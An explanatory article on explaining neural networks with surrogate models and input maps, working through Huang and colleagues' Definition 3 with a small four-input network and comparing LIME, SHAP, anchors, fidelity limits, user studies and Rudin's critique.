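# Explaining a whole neural network with a simpler model and an input map

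## The definition and a small worked example

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each kind of object the photograph could show. Training sets the function's numerical weights, and anyone who has the weights can compute the output for any input. But a person learns very little from reading them about why the network produced a given output, or what it would do with the next photograph.

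One way to explain a neural network is to leave it unchanged and build a simpler model, called a surrogate, such as a short list of if-then rules or a small decision tree. If the surrogate's outputs match the network's closely enough, people can study the surrogate instead. A surrogate usually also needs an input map, a function that converts the original input into quantities a person can name, such as whether the animal in a picture has wings. Without the map, a rule might refer to the brightness of pixel 40,312 and be no easier to follow than the network.

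Huang, Kroening and colleagues formally defined this arrangement, under the name "model explanation", in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The definition takes up a few lines of the survey, which reviews 202 papers on verification, testing, attacks and interpretability and was published in *Computer Science Review* in 2020.

### Definition 3

Huang and colleagues number a network's layers from 1 to K and write s1 for the number of inputs and sK for the number of outputs. Each neuron after the input layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and adds a constant, the bias. Neurons in the middle layers, called hidden units, then apply an activation function to the result. A popular one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with 0 and leaves other values unchanged. Together, the layers compute a function f: ℝ^s1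 → ℝ^sK, which takes s1 real numbers and returns sK real numbers. In classification, the network chooses the label whose output is largest.

Definition 3 of the survey starts from f and describes a model explanation as a pair of functions:

- the surrogate, g1: ℝ^a1 → ℝ^a2, which is "a representation of f" and has a1 ≤ s1 and a2 ≤ sK;
- the input map, g2: ℝ^s1 → ℝ^a1, which turns original inputs into "valid inputs" of g1.

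The two functions are numbered in reverse order of use. To get the pair's prediction for an input x, one applies the input map g2 and then the surrogate g1, which gives g1(g2(x)).

The two inequalities come from how Huang and colleagues picture explanation. Someone extracts an intermediate representation from the network and then shows it to a person. Networks have far more dimensions than people can take in, so the representation should have fewer. Huang and colleagues add informally that the surrogate should be simpler than the network, comprehensible to a user, and usable for prediction "with certain loss", but their formal definition includes none of these conditions.

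### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with four inputs, x1 to x4, each of them 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 + x4 − 1)

Its single output is h1 + h2 − 0.5, and the answer is yes when the output is above 0. So s1 = 4 and sK = 1. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so the output is 0.5 and the answer is yes. On (1, 0, 1, 0), both hidden units are 0, so the output is −0.5 and the answer is no.

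Each hidden unit rises above 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. That suggests the input map g2(x) = (x1 + x2, x3 + x4), which counts the ones in each half of the input. The surrogate g1 takes the two counts and outputs yes if either equals 2. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, a1 = 2 and a2 = 1, and both inequalities hold. The map g2 sends the 16 possible settings of the four inputs to nine pairs of counts.

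| x1 + x2 | x3 + x4 | Settings with these counts | h1 | h2 | Network output | Network's answer | Surrogate's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no | no |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
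| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | yes | yes |

Seven settings give yes and nine give no, and the surrogate agrees with the network on all 16. One person could explain the surrogate and input map to another by saying that the answer is yes when at least one half of the input is full. The input map discards some detail, since (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) both become (1, 0), but the network gives the same answer for both.

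The surrogate matches the network's answer but not the underlying number. The network outputs 1.5 when both halves are full and 0.5 when only one is, while the surrogate returns 1 in both cases. A surrogate that returned ReLU(a − 1) + ReLU(b − 1) − 0.5 for counts a and b would match the number too, but it would look much like the network.

### Explanations of one input, and of training

Huang and colleagues compare model explanation with two other kinds of explanation. One of these, instance-wise explanation, explains the network's output for a single input x. It is another representation of x, a list of t numbers with t ≤ s1, that should contain the simple but essential information behind f(x). A typical example is a map that highlights the decisive pixels in one photograph.

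SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), illustrates the difference. It assigns a weight to each feature of one input, so that a constant plus the weights equals the network's output on that input. A feature's weight is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), we start with every feature at 0 and switch x1, x2 and x4 to 1 in each possible order. (Lundberg and Lee average over the values that a missing feature might take; we use 0 to keep the arithmetic short.) The output starts at −0.5 and rises to 0.5 once x1 and x2 are both 1, regardless of x4. Each of x1 and x2 completes the pair in half of the orders, so each gets a weight of 0.5, and x4 gets 0. The constant and the weights add up to −0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which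 is the network's output on this input.

At (0, 1, 1, 1), the same calculation gives x4 a weight of 0.5 and x2 a weight of 0. Each explanation is correct for its own input but would be wrong for the other input.

Methods of this sort also map between original and simplified inputs, but in the opposite direction to g2. Their map, which Lundberg and Lee write as h_x, takes a string of on-off switches and returns an original input to feed to the network. Each x has its own h_x. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the exact conditions, which are that h_x is one-to-one and that some string of switches returns x itself. In the example, h_x(1, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 1). The input map of Definition 3 takes the original input and is the same function for every x.

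An information-flow explanation concerns the training process. It applies to a family of networks with built-in randomness. It consists of an encoder, which maps the input to a representation at some layer k, and a decoder, which maps that representation to the output. Both are probability distributions. Researchers use them to track how much information about the input and the output each layer keeps during training, hoping to learn why training produced the function it did. Confusingly, Huang and colleagues reuse the letters g1 and g2 for the encoder and the decoder.

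### An earlier definition without an input map

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues had already defined a "black box model explanation" problem earlier that year in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018). The problem is to find a procedure that takes a dataset D and a classifier b whose reasoning people cannot follow, and returns a comprehensible global predictor, c_g, that can mimic b. A further function, called an explanator, must be able to derive from c_g a set of explanations that people can understand, such as a decision tree or a set of rules.

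This definition includes comprehensibility and mimicry, which Huang and colleagues mention only in their commentary on their own definition. Guidotti and colleagues measure mimicry by fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's answers match the network's. They distinguish fidelity from accuracy, which is how closely a model's answers match the true ones. A surrogate should reproduce the network's errors, so one with high fidelity to a bad network will also be inaccurate.

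Their definition has no input map, though. The predictor c_g takes the same features as b. This is fine for the four-input network, where a short rule list is enough: if x1 and x2 are both 1, yes; otherwise, if x3 and x4 are both 1, yes; otherwise no. It is a considerable limitation for images and text. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that some standard interpretable models cannot work on such data directly and that someone has to transform it for them. Definition 3 explicitly includes this transformation and gives it a symbol, which is its main advance over the earlier version.

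Guidotti and colleagues call the counterpart of the instance-wise explanation "outcome explanation". It gives the reasons for one decision and need not cover the rest of the classifier's logic. They treat inspection, which produces a picture or description of the classifier's behaviour without a surrogate, as a separate problem. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the division as one between global explainers, which explain the whole model, and local explainers, which explain single outcomes.

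### What Definition 3 leaves open

The definition sets no standard for how closely a surrogate must match the network. Suppose the surrogate for the four-input network used only the first count and output yes when it equalled 2. It would wrongly output no for the three settings in which only the second half is full, and agree with the network on 13 of 16. A surrogate that always output no would agree on nine. It is hard to say that either surrogate fails the definition, because only the phrase "a representation of f" ties g1 to the network, and Huang and colleagues do not define it. They do define validity for instance-wise explanations. An evaluation function that stands for human judgement scores each explanation between 0 and 1, and an explanation is valid if its score exceeds 1 − ε for some small ε. They give no such test for model explanations, and this one would suit them poorly, because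 people can rate an explanation highly and still be wrong about the network.

Adding a threshold would rule out the worst surrogates but could still leave several to choose from. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) exploits this freedom with LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for rule lists with a low combined score for disagreement with the classifier, unequal treatment of two groups, and length. On US census data about income and on records of criminal offenders in Florida, it found rule lists that matched an unfair classifier closely but were considerably less unfair. A company could show an auditor such a list and go on using the classifier.

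The phrase "valid inputs" is equally vague. The example surrogate takes inputs from ℝ², which includes the pairs (3, −1) and (1.5, 0.2), but no setting of four binary inputs produces either pair. Whoever built the surrogate decides whether they are valid. This vagueness matters more when the surrogate's inputs are concepts, meaning properties with human names. If g2 returns 1 for "has wings" when the picture shows a dog, g1 can still process the value, but the resulting explanation describes an animal that isn't in the picture.

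Definition 3 lets f accept any real numbers, but the example's surrogate was scored only on inputs of zeros and ones. On (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), the first hidden unit is 0.8 and the network outputs 0.3, which means yes. The counts are (1.8, 0), and neither equals 2, so the surrogate outputs no. Anyone who reports that the pair is exact therefore has to add "on the 16 binary inputs", but the definition has no place to state this restriction.

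The definition maps inputs but not outputs. Suppose the four-input network has two output neurons, a "no" neuron that is always 0 and a "yes" neuron that equals h1 + h2 − 0.5. Now sK = 2, while the surrogate still has a2 = 1. On (1, 1, 0, 1), the network returns (0, 0.5) and the surrogate returns 1. To compare them, we must first decide that 1 means "the yes neuron has the larger value". This rule is obvious, but choosing one needs more thought when the network has a thousand classes and the surrogate only separates animals from vehicles, because grouping the classes hides every confusion between two breeds of dog.

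The most serious gap is that the inequalities limit the number of inputs and outputs of the surrogate, but not the complexity of its computation. Let g2(x) = 8·x1 + 4·x2 + 2·x3 + x4. This packs the four inputs into one whole number from 0 to 15, and a surrogate that outputs yes for 3, 7, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 is exact. By the measure of Definition 3, it is smaller than the pair of counts, with a1 = 1 instead of 2, but it is a much worse explanation.

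Pushed further, the same freedom admits two pairs that explain nothing:

- **g1 = f and g2 = the identity**, the function that returns its input unchanged. Then a1 = s1 and a2 = sK, which the inequalities permit, and the reader gets the original network back.
- **g1 = the identity and g2 = f**. Then a1 and a2 both equal sK, which is allowed whenever the network has no more outputs than inputs. The surrogate is trivially easy to understand, because the input map does all the work.

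Both pairs have perfect fidelity on every input, so a fidelity threshold would not exclude them. Anyone can make other pairs between these two by cutting a network at a layer with at most s1 neurons and calling the part before the cut g2 and the part after it g1. In the four-input network, this gives g2(x) = (h1, h2) and a surrogate that outputs yes if h1 + h2 is above 0.5. This surrogate is fairly readable, but cutting a large image classifier just before its last layer gives a surrogate that is a simple weighted sum of quantities nobody can name.

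Lundberg and Lee address the case g1 = f in their account of single predictions. They argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a deep network cannot be its own explanation because it is not easy to understand, so they require an "interpretable approximation" instead. On that view, g1 = f might be acceptable for the four-input network, but this depends on the reader and cannot be determined from the values of a1 and a2.

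The case g2 = f has a close parallel in a later paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which examines causal abstraction. This approach uses an alignment map to match a network's internal values to the steps of an algorithm that people can read. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map may take any form. In the experiments, non-linear maps scored over 80% on a standard measure of such a match even for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem but risks missing whatever a network encodes non-linearly. In model explanations, g2 therefore needs its own limit.

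Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, had by then shown what a fuller definition could look like, although for single predictions. Their method, LIME, selects from a family of simple models the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g).

The term L measures how unfaithful g is to f near x, where π_x gives less weight to inputs further away. The term Ω measures the complexity of g, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. Guidotti and colleagues point out that researchers mostly estimate complexity by the size of the model, which only roughly approximates how hard it is to understand. Even with this rough measure, a surrogate that merely copied the network (g = f) would have a very large Ω, although L would be zero. Ω would not detect g2 = f, because it applies only to the surrogate. LIME avoids this problem by fixing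 the simplified inputs beforehand, as the presence or absence of words or image patches.

### One explanation for all inputs, or one for each

Huang and colleagues say a model explanation should use "a single simpler model" for all inputs, so they exclude LIME and SHAP, which produce a different simple model for each input. Guidotti and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call an explanation global if a person can follow the whole reasoning that leads to every possible outcome, and local if it gives the reasons for only one specific decision. The distinction is worth keeping because, as Ribeiro and colleagues put it, "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity". A local explanation can be right about one input and useless for others.

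Definition 3 does not separate explanations of a whole model from explanations of single predictions. Suppose g2 is the identity, and g1(x) runs LIME at x and returns the output of the resulting linear model. The dimensions fit, so LIME counts as a model explanation under this definition.

Huang and colleagues do not follow this definition consistently in their own classification either. The passage that excludes LIME also allows "a set of simpler models", and it lists anchors and local linear classifiers as model explanations, alongside decision trees and automata. Their summary table marks anchors and local linear classifiers as local in scope, which they define as covering only the region close to one instance. The table also lists influence functions as a global model explanation, although these trace a network's behaviour back to individual training examples and use neither a surrogate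 nor an input map.

Anchors are local explanations. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines an anchor for an input x as a rule such that an input drawn at random from those that satisfy it gets the same answer as x with probability at least τ, set at 0.95. For (1, 1, 0, 1), the rule "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" is an anchor with probability 1, but it covers only four of the 16 settings. Covering all 16 takes two rules for yes and four for no, the latter of the form "x1 = 0 and x3 = 0". For the larger models in its experiments, the paper describes the anchors found as covering part of the input space, and it classes the method with those that explain individual predictions "instead of the whole model at once".

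Researchers have not agreed on how large a region "local" refers to. Local surrogate methods build a set of inputs around the instance, record the network's answers, and fit a simple model to those answers. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, compared six such methods on one instance and one network and found that they sampled very different neighbourhoods. LIME drew points from a bell curve centred on the instance. Another method, GSLS, drew them from a ball around the nearest point where the network's answer changes. Two explanations of the same prediction can therefore conflict because they describe different regions.

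It is harder to tell whether local linear classifiers fit the definition. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a ReLU network computes a linear formula as long as no hidden unit switches between on and off. Each on/off pattern defines a flat-sided region of inputs with its own formula. The four-input network has two hidden units, so it has four patterns.

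| Hidden units above 0 | Network output in that region |
|---|---|
| neither | −0.5 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 − 1.5 |
| h2 only | x3 + x4 − 1.5 |
| both | x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 − 2.5 |

The four formulas reproduce the network exactly, even on fractional inputs. For (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0), the second row gives the correct output, 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, whereas the surrogate built on whole counts gave the wrong one. Each formula is local, but the full set is global and has perfect fidelity. As a function from inputs to outputs, the set is still f, so Definition 3 cannot distinguish it from the empty pair in which g1 = f. The formulas only write f in a different form, which helps only if there are few enough of them to read.

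A network with N hidden ReLU units can have up to 2^N formulas. Chu and colleagues found far fewer in practice. A network with 22 hidden units had 266, where the maximum is about 4.2 million, and a network with ten hidden units that distinguished pictures of ankle boots from pictures of bags had 78. When they trained the same architectures under constraints that favour sparse, non-negative weights, the counts fell to 41 and 3 respectively. A person can at least look at three linear formulas over 784 pixels. For each network, Chu and colleagues display as images only the formula whose region holds the most examples, and in the images from the unconstrained boot-and-bag network the ankle and heel of the boot stand out. Their method, OpenBox, computes the formulas for the regions that contain training examples and adds another whenever an input lands in a new region, so it does not list every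 region in advance.

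## Deciding what the explanation must answer and what form it takes

Definition 3 does not include the purpose of an explanation, but that is the first thing to decide when building one. A doctor may want to know which patients a network will flag, an engineer which part of the network to repair, and a regulator whether race affects the score. A surrogate that predicts the flags perfectly can be useless to the engineer and mislead the regulator.

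### Queries, candidates and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a notation for these choices. The title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It asks researchers to declare a task before they look for an explanation. The task is a triple (μ, ℰ, D):

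- μ is a probability distribution over queries. A query is any well-defined question about the network, such as its output on a certain input, or its output when someone holds a hidden unit at 0.
- ℰ is the class of admissible explanations, such as all rule lists with at most five rules.
- D is a measure of error, which compares the surrogate's answer to a query with the network's.

The risk of a candidate explanation e is its average error over the queries:

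L(e) = E[D(q, S_e(q))],

where S_e(q) is the surrogate's answer to the query q, and D compares it with what the network does. The best explanation is the member of ℰ with the lowest risk. If even that risk is high, the class doesn't suit the network.

For the four-input network, let μ give equal weight to the 16 binary inputs, each paired with the query "yes or no?". Let ℰ contain the rule lists over the two counts, and let D be 0 when the surrogate's answer matches the network's and 1 when it differs. The risk is then the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. It is 0 for the rule "yes if either count is 2", 3/16 for the rule that checks only the first count, and 7/16 for the surrogate that always outputs no.

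Changing any part of the triple can change the result. If x3 is always 0 in practice, μ should give no weight to inputs where x3 is 1, and the rule that checks only the first count becomes exact. If D is the squared difference from the network's numerical output, a rule list that returns 0.5 for yes and −0.5 for no has a risk of 1/16, because the network returns 1.5 on (1, 1, 1, 1). If μ includes the query "what would the answer be on (1, 1, 0, 1) with h1 held at 0?", the surrogate needs a part that corresponds to h1. In the rule list, that part is the rule about the first count, and deleting it gives the correct answer, "no". The surrogate that looks up a whole number from 0 to 15 has no such part.

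*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly matches kinds of query to goals. Researchers need queries about observed behaviour to describe a network, queries about new inputs to predict it, and queries about interventions to control it. Whether a triple is correct depends on its purpose, and a researcher can choose one that favours a preferred explanation. The paper only requires researchers to report their choice, so that readers can see the assumptions behind it.

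The choice of D also matters in practice. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to networks that play video games. For one network that lands a spacecraft, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression did so in 73.0%. But when the surrogates played the game, the tree earned 45.6% of the network's score and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. Qian and colleagues treat the score as the main measure. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the network, but much less for someone who wants to understand it, since a surrogate that scores nearly twice as high is evidently playing differently.

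### Choosing a form

The class ℰ usually begins with a choice of form. Each form makes some questions easy to answer and others hard.

| Form | Question it suits | For the four-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or additive model | How much does each input push the output up or down? | Yes if 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 is at least 4 (correct on 15 of 16) |
| Rule list | Which condition decided this case? | If x1 and x2 are both 1, yes; otherwise, if x3 and x4 are both 1, yes; otherwise no |
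| Decision tree | What would have to change for a different answer? | Six tests, starting with x1 |
| Automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them) | What does the network keep track of as it reads a sequence? | After two digits, remember only whether both were 1 |
| Formula | How does the numerical output vary with the inputs? | x1·x2 + x3·x4 − 0.5 |
| Sparse feature graph (a diagram of the few internal features that matter and their connections) | Which internal parts produced this output, and what happens if one is switched off? | x1 and x2 feed h1, x3 and x4 feed h2, and both feed the output |

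All of these except the linear model are exact on the 16 binary inputs. No linear model can be exact, because it would have to score (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) above its threshold for yes, and (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1) below it. This is impossible because each pair uses every weight once, so both pairs have the same total score. A linear model cannot express that x1 matters only when x2 is also 1.

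A different input map can remove the problem. An additive model sums one function per input, and the functions need not be straight lines. If its inputs are the two counts, it can be exact by adding one point for each count that equals 2 and outputting yes when the total is at least one. The form and the input map therefore have to be chosen together.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can be readable. A model is simulatable if a person can take in all of it at once and work out its output by hand, as with shallow trees, short formulas and linear models. A model is decomposable if a person can understand its parts separately. Large additive models are decomposable because a reader can look at one curve at a time, but few people could simulate one by adding up forty curves in their head.

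The audience's familiarity with a type of model also matters. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that doctors and scientists already use linear models, whereas trees suit cases where features interact. But a small change in the data can alter a test near the top of a tree and so change everything below it.

The form of the explanation must also fit the network's output. Qian and colleagues used linear regression to predict the number of the action a network would take, then rounded the result. In a game with 18 actions, the surrogate's score fell to roughly zero. The numbers are only labels, so the action numbered halfway between 4 and 12 has no particular relation to either.

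### How much size is worth

Bigger surrogates can usually match a network more closely, so the builder needs some way to trade fidelity against size. A standard objective is

infidelity + λ × size,

where infidelity is the risk L(e) and λ is the price of one unit of size. LIME's objective has the same structure. It is also an old habit in statistics, where, as Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from learning machines*, describe, analysts often begin by looking for a "minimal model" with as few parameters as possible.

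Take trees that test the two counts, and let size be the number of tests.

| Surrogate | Tests | Disagreements | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 0 | 7 of 16 | 0.4375 |
| Yes if the first count is 2 | 1 | 3 of 16 | 0.1875 + λ |
| Yes if either count is 2 | 2 | 0 of 16 | 2λ |

The exact tree is best when λ is below 0.1875, the tree with one test is best between 0.1875 and 0.25, and always outputting "no" is best above 0.25. At λ = 0.1, an extra test is worth including only if it removes disagreements on more than 10% of the inputs.

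Without the counts, the same λ gives a worse surrogate. A tree that tests x1 to x4 directly needs six tests to be exact, for a total of 0.6. The tree with the lowest total at λ = 0.1 uses two tests to check whether x1 and x2 are both 1, and disagrees with the network on three inputs. Its total is 0.3875, compared with 0.2 for the exact tree on counts. The counts look better because the objective penalizes the size of the surrogate but not the complexity of the input map.

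*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) lists the number of nodes and the maximum depth as the usual measures of a tree's size. Depth limits the work of tracing one prediction, while the number of nodes matters more to someone who wants to check the whole tree. Whichever measure is used, λ depends on how much a reader can follow.

### What people can follow

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's yes-or-no output by hand and then say what it would be after a small change to the input. Each person saw a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, all trained on artificial data with two to five inputs. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best.

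| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would get 50% on each question, so with the network, people did no better than chance on the changed input. Even for trees, supposedly the easy case, nearly a quarter of the answers were wrong. Accuracy on trees fell as the number of operations rose. In one example tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and one ten levels down took 32. The comparison between forms is less certain, because the logistic regression required multiplication and an exponential, which a different presentation might have avoided.

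The results for rule sets were different. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not stall. They used handwritten rules to recommend food or medicine to imaginary aliens. Lengthening the rule set from two lines to five or ten slowed people by about a second per added line but had no significant effect on accuracy. Each new concept, such as a named combination of symptoms, added about six seconds. People were faster when the combination was written out inside the rule than when it had its own name and definition. The screening probably raised accuracy, and participants were told to put accuracy ahead of speed, so the results mostly show that willing people can cope with ten lines if they have time.

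Smaller studies suggest that people can use longer explanations with help. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of a 20-rule list, with one to three conditions per rule. They answered most questions correctly but slowed down when they had to compare several rules. Ordered lists can also be harder to use, because each rule applies only if all the earlier ones fail. In *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017), students made predictions from five kinds of rule model and were least accurate with an ordered list.

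Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, tested a real surrogate on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students answered questions about a model of diabetes risk, using either a 31-node tree or a rule list extracted from it. They did as well or better with the tree, particularly, as Páez notes, on questions about which patient groups were at high risk. But the students had unusual training, and a patient might not be able to follow a 31-node tree.

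Fidelity and readability scores mean little as a pair unless both come from the same surrogate. Researchers do not always test people on the surrogate whose fidelity they report. Qian and colleagues measured fidelity and game scores on their full trees, but they print the trees cut to a depth of three so that they are legible. They also had 50 people predict a tree's actions in Ms. Pac-Man, but they used only one tree, so the study cannot show which form or size is easiest to follow.

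### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining a network with a surrogate is misplaced when decisions seriously affect people's lives. A surrogate that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary, and any other surrogate is wrong wherever the two differ. If they agree on 90% of cases, the surrogate gives a wrong account of one case in ten, and the person relying on it may not know which. The surrogate is also a second model to check for faults.

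Agreement is not enough either, because a surrogate can copy the outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

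Rudin's alternative is to train an interpretable model from the start. Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for such decisions without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

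The four-input network supports the first part of the argument because the rule "yes if either count is 2" is exact on binary inputs. Someone who has only binary inputs could use the rule and discard the network.

In 2017, before Rudin's paper, Bastani and colleagues argued that using a simple model in place of a complex one often reduces accuracy. They instead wanted the surrogate to help data scientists find faults in the complex model. An imperfect surrogate can still be valuable for this purpose. If developers see from the tree that the model may rely on something odd, they can test the model directly, and a false alarm wastes only some of their time. The tree can still miss a fault, so they cannot use it to certify that a model is safe. This defence of surrogates is more persuasive for images and language, where few simple models perform nearly as well as large networks, than for the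 tables of criminal records that Rudin has in mind.

One could reply to Rudin that small errors may not matter to readers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs of data over time. Each graph had a highlighted region that supposedly decided the classification. This region overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. This is weak support for a surrogate that is right 90% of the time. The study also tested highlighting instead of rules or trees, and some people who predicted well still described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

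Páez questions whether a surrogate has to be true, and calls surrogates "epistemic tools". They give people understanding if they help them use the network and reason correctly about what it would do in other circumstances. The surrogate must approximate the network reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. Scientists also learn from toy models that are literally false, such as a gas whose molecules never collide. Páez compares very simple surrogates to these models but does not think they are idealisations of either standard kind. A Galilean idealisation is a temporary simplification that scientists hope to remove as their methods improve, but a surrogate with all the detail restored would just be the network again. An Aristotelian idealisation keeps only the true causes of a phenomenon, whereas several surrogates with different features can fit a network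 equally well.

Two of Páez's three main examples do little to answer Rudin, because they are the kind of model she recommends. One is a set of decision lists for stroke risk and the other is a checklist for pretrial release. Their developers trained both on data, not on the outputs of a black box. The checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court, yet it matched random forests trained on 64 features. The third example, Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for diabetes, is a surrogate.

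Páez's standard for understanding is also stricter than the two conditions suggest. A linear model of COMPAS that uses race might approximate the scores well and be easy to read. But if COMPAS does not use race, the linear model would wrongly predict that changing only a defendant's race changes the score. Similarly, a patient who decides to lower their cholesterol after reading the diabetes tree will change the original model's prediction only if that model responds to cholesterol as the tree does. For such uses, μ has to include queries in which only one feature changes, because high agreement on past cases is not enough.

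## Building the map from original inputs to the surrogate's inputs

A network that scores patients from a table of named measurements may need no input map, because a decision tree can test the same columns. For images, sound and text, the map g2 has to be built. It should keep all the information the network uses, because no surrogate can recover what g2 discards. But if g2 performs most of the network's computation itself, little is left for the surrogate to explain.

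### The upper limit on fidelity

Suppose g2 turns two different inputs into the same surrogate input z. The surrogate returns g1(z) for both, so if the network answers yes to one and no to the other, the surrogate must be wrong about one of them. The best possible g1 returns, for each z, whichever answer the network gives most often among the inputs that become z. Let f(x) stand here for the network's answer, not its numerical output. Then for any g1,

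P(g1(g2(x)) = f(x)) = Σ_z P(g2(x) = z, f(x) = g1(z)) ≤ Σ_z max_c P(g2(x) = z, f(x) = c),

where c ranges over the possible answers. The right-hand side does not contain g1. It is a limit on the fidelity of every tree, rule list or formula that uses this input map on this distribution of inputs.

In the running example, g2 returned two counts, x1 + x2 and x3 + x4. Suppose it returned only the total, x1 + x2 + x3 + x4.

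| Total | Inputs | Network says yes | Network says no | Most that g1 can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A surrogate whose only input is the total can agree with the network on at most 14 of the 16 inputs. The network outputs yes for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) and no for the other four inputs with two ones, but the surrogate must give all six the same answer because they have the same total.

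We can reject an input map if its limit is low, but a map with a high limit may still be a poor explanation. One example is packing the four inputs into one whole number, which has a limit of 16 out of 16.

### Maps made by hand

The same calculation works for other simple maps of the four-input network.

| Type of map | What the surrogate receives | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of inputs | x1 and x2 | 13 of 16 |
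| Subset of inputs | x1, x2 and x3 | 13 of 16 |
| Aggregate | the two counts | 16 of 16 |
| Discretised aggregate | whether each count is at least 1 | 10 of 16 |
| Discretised aggregate | whether each count is 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Projection | 2·x1 + 2·x2 + x3 + x4 | 15 of 16 |

The simplest map keeps a subset of the original inputs, each with its original meaning. But some inputs are only useful together. Adding x3 to x1 and x2 does not raise the limit, because x3 affects the answer only in combination with x4. A search that adds inputs one at a time and stops when the next one brings no improvement would therefore miss the pair.

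Aggregates such as counts, averages and ratios can capture these combinations, but whoever designs them must already have a guess about what the network computes. Here the two counts came from reading the weights, which nobody can do for a large network.

Discretising replaces a number with a category, such as "high" for a blood pressure above some cut-off. The choice of cut-off affects how much information is lost. Testing whether each count is 2 loses nothing, but testing whether each is at least 1 leaves a best possible score only one higher than always answering no. Rounding fractional inputs loses more information. It maps both (0.9, 0.9, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 0), although the network outputs 0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second.

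A projection replaces the inputs with a few weighted sums of them, which can retain much of the information. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) reduced images of handwritten digits to a single number, their position along the direction in which the images vary most. That number distinguished odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. But it is a weighted sum of hundreds of pixels and doesn't match any concept people have a name for. Simplifying a network's internal vectors with singular vectors or clusters has the same drawback.

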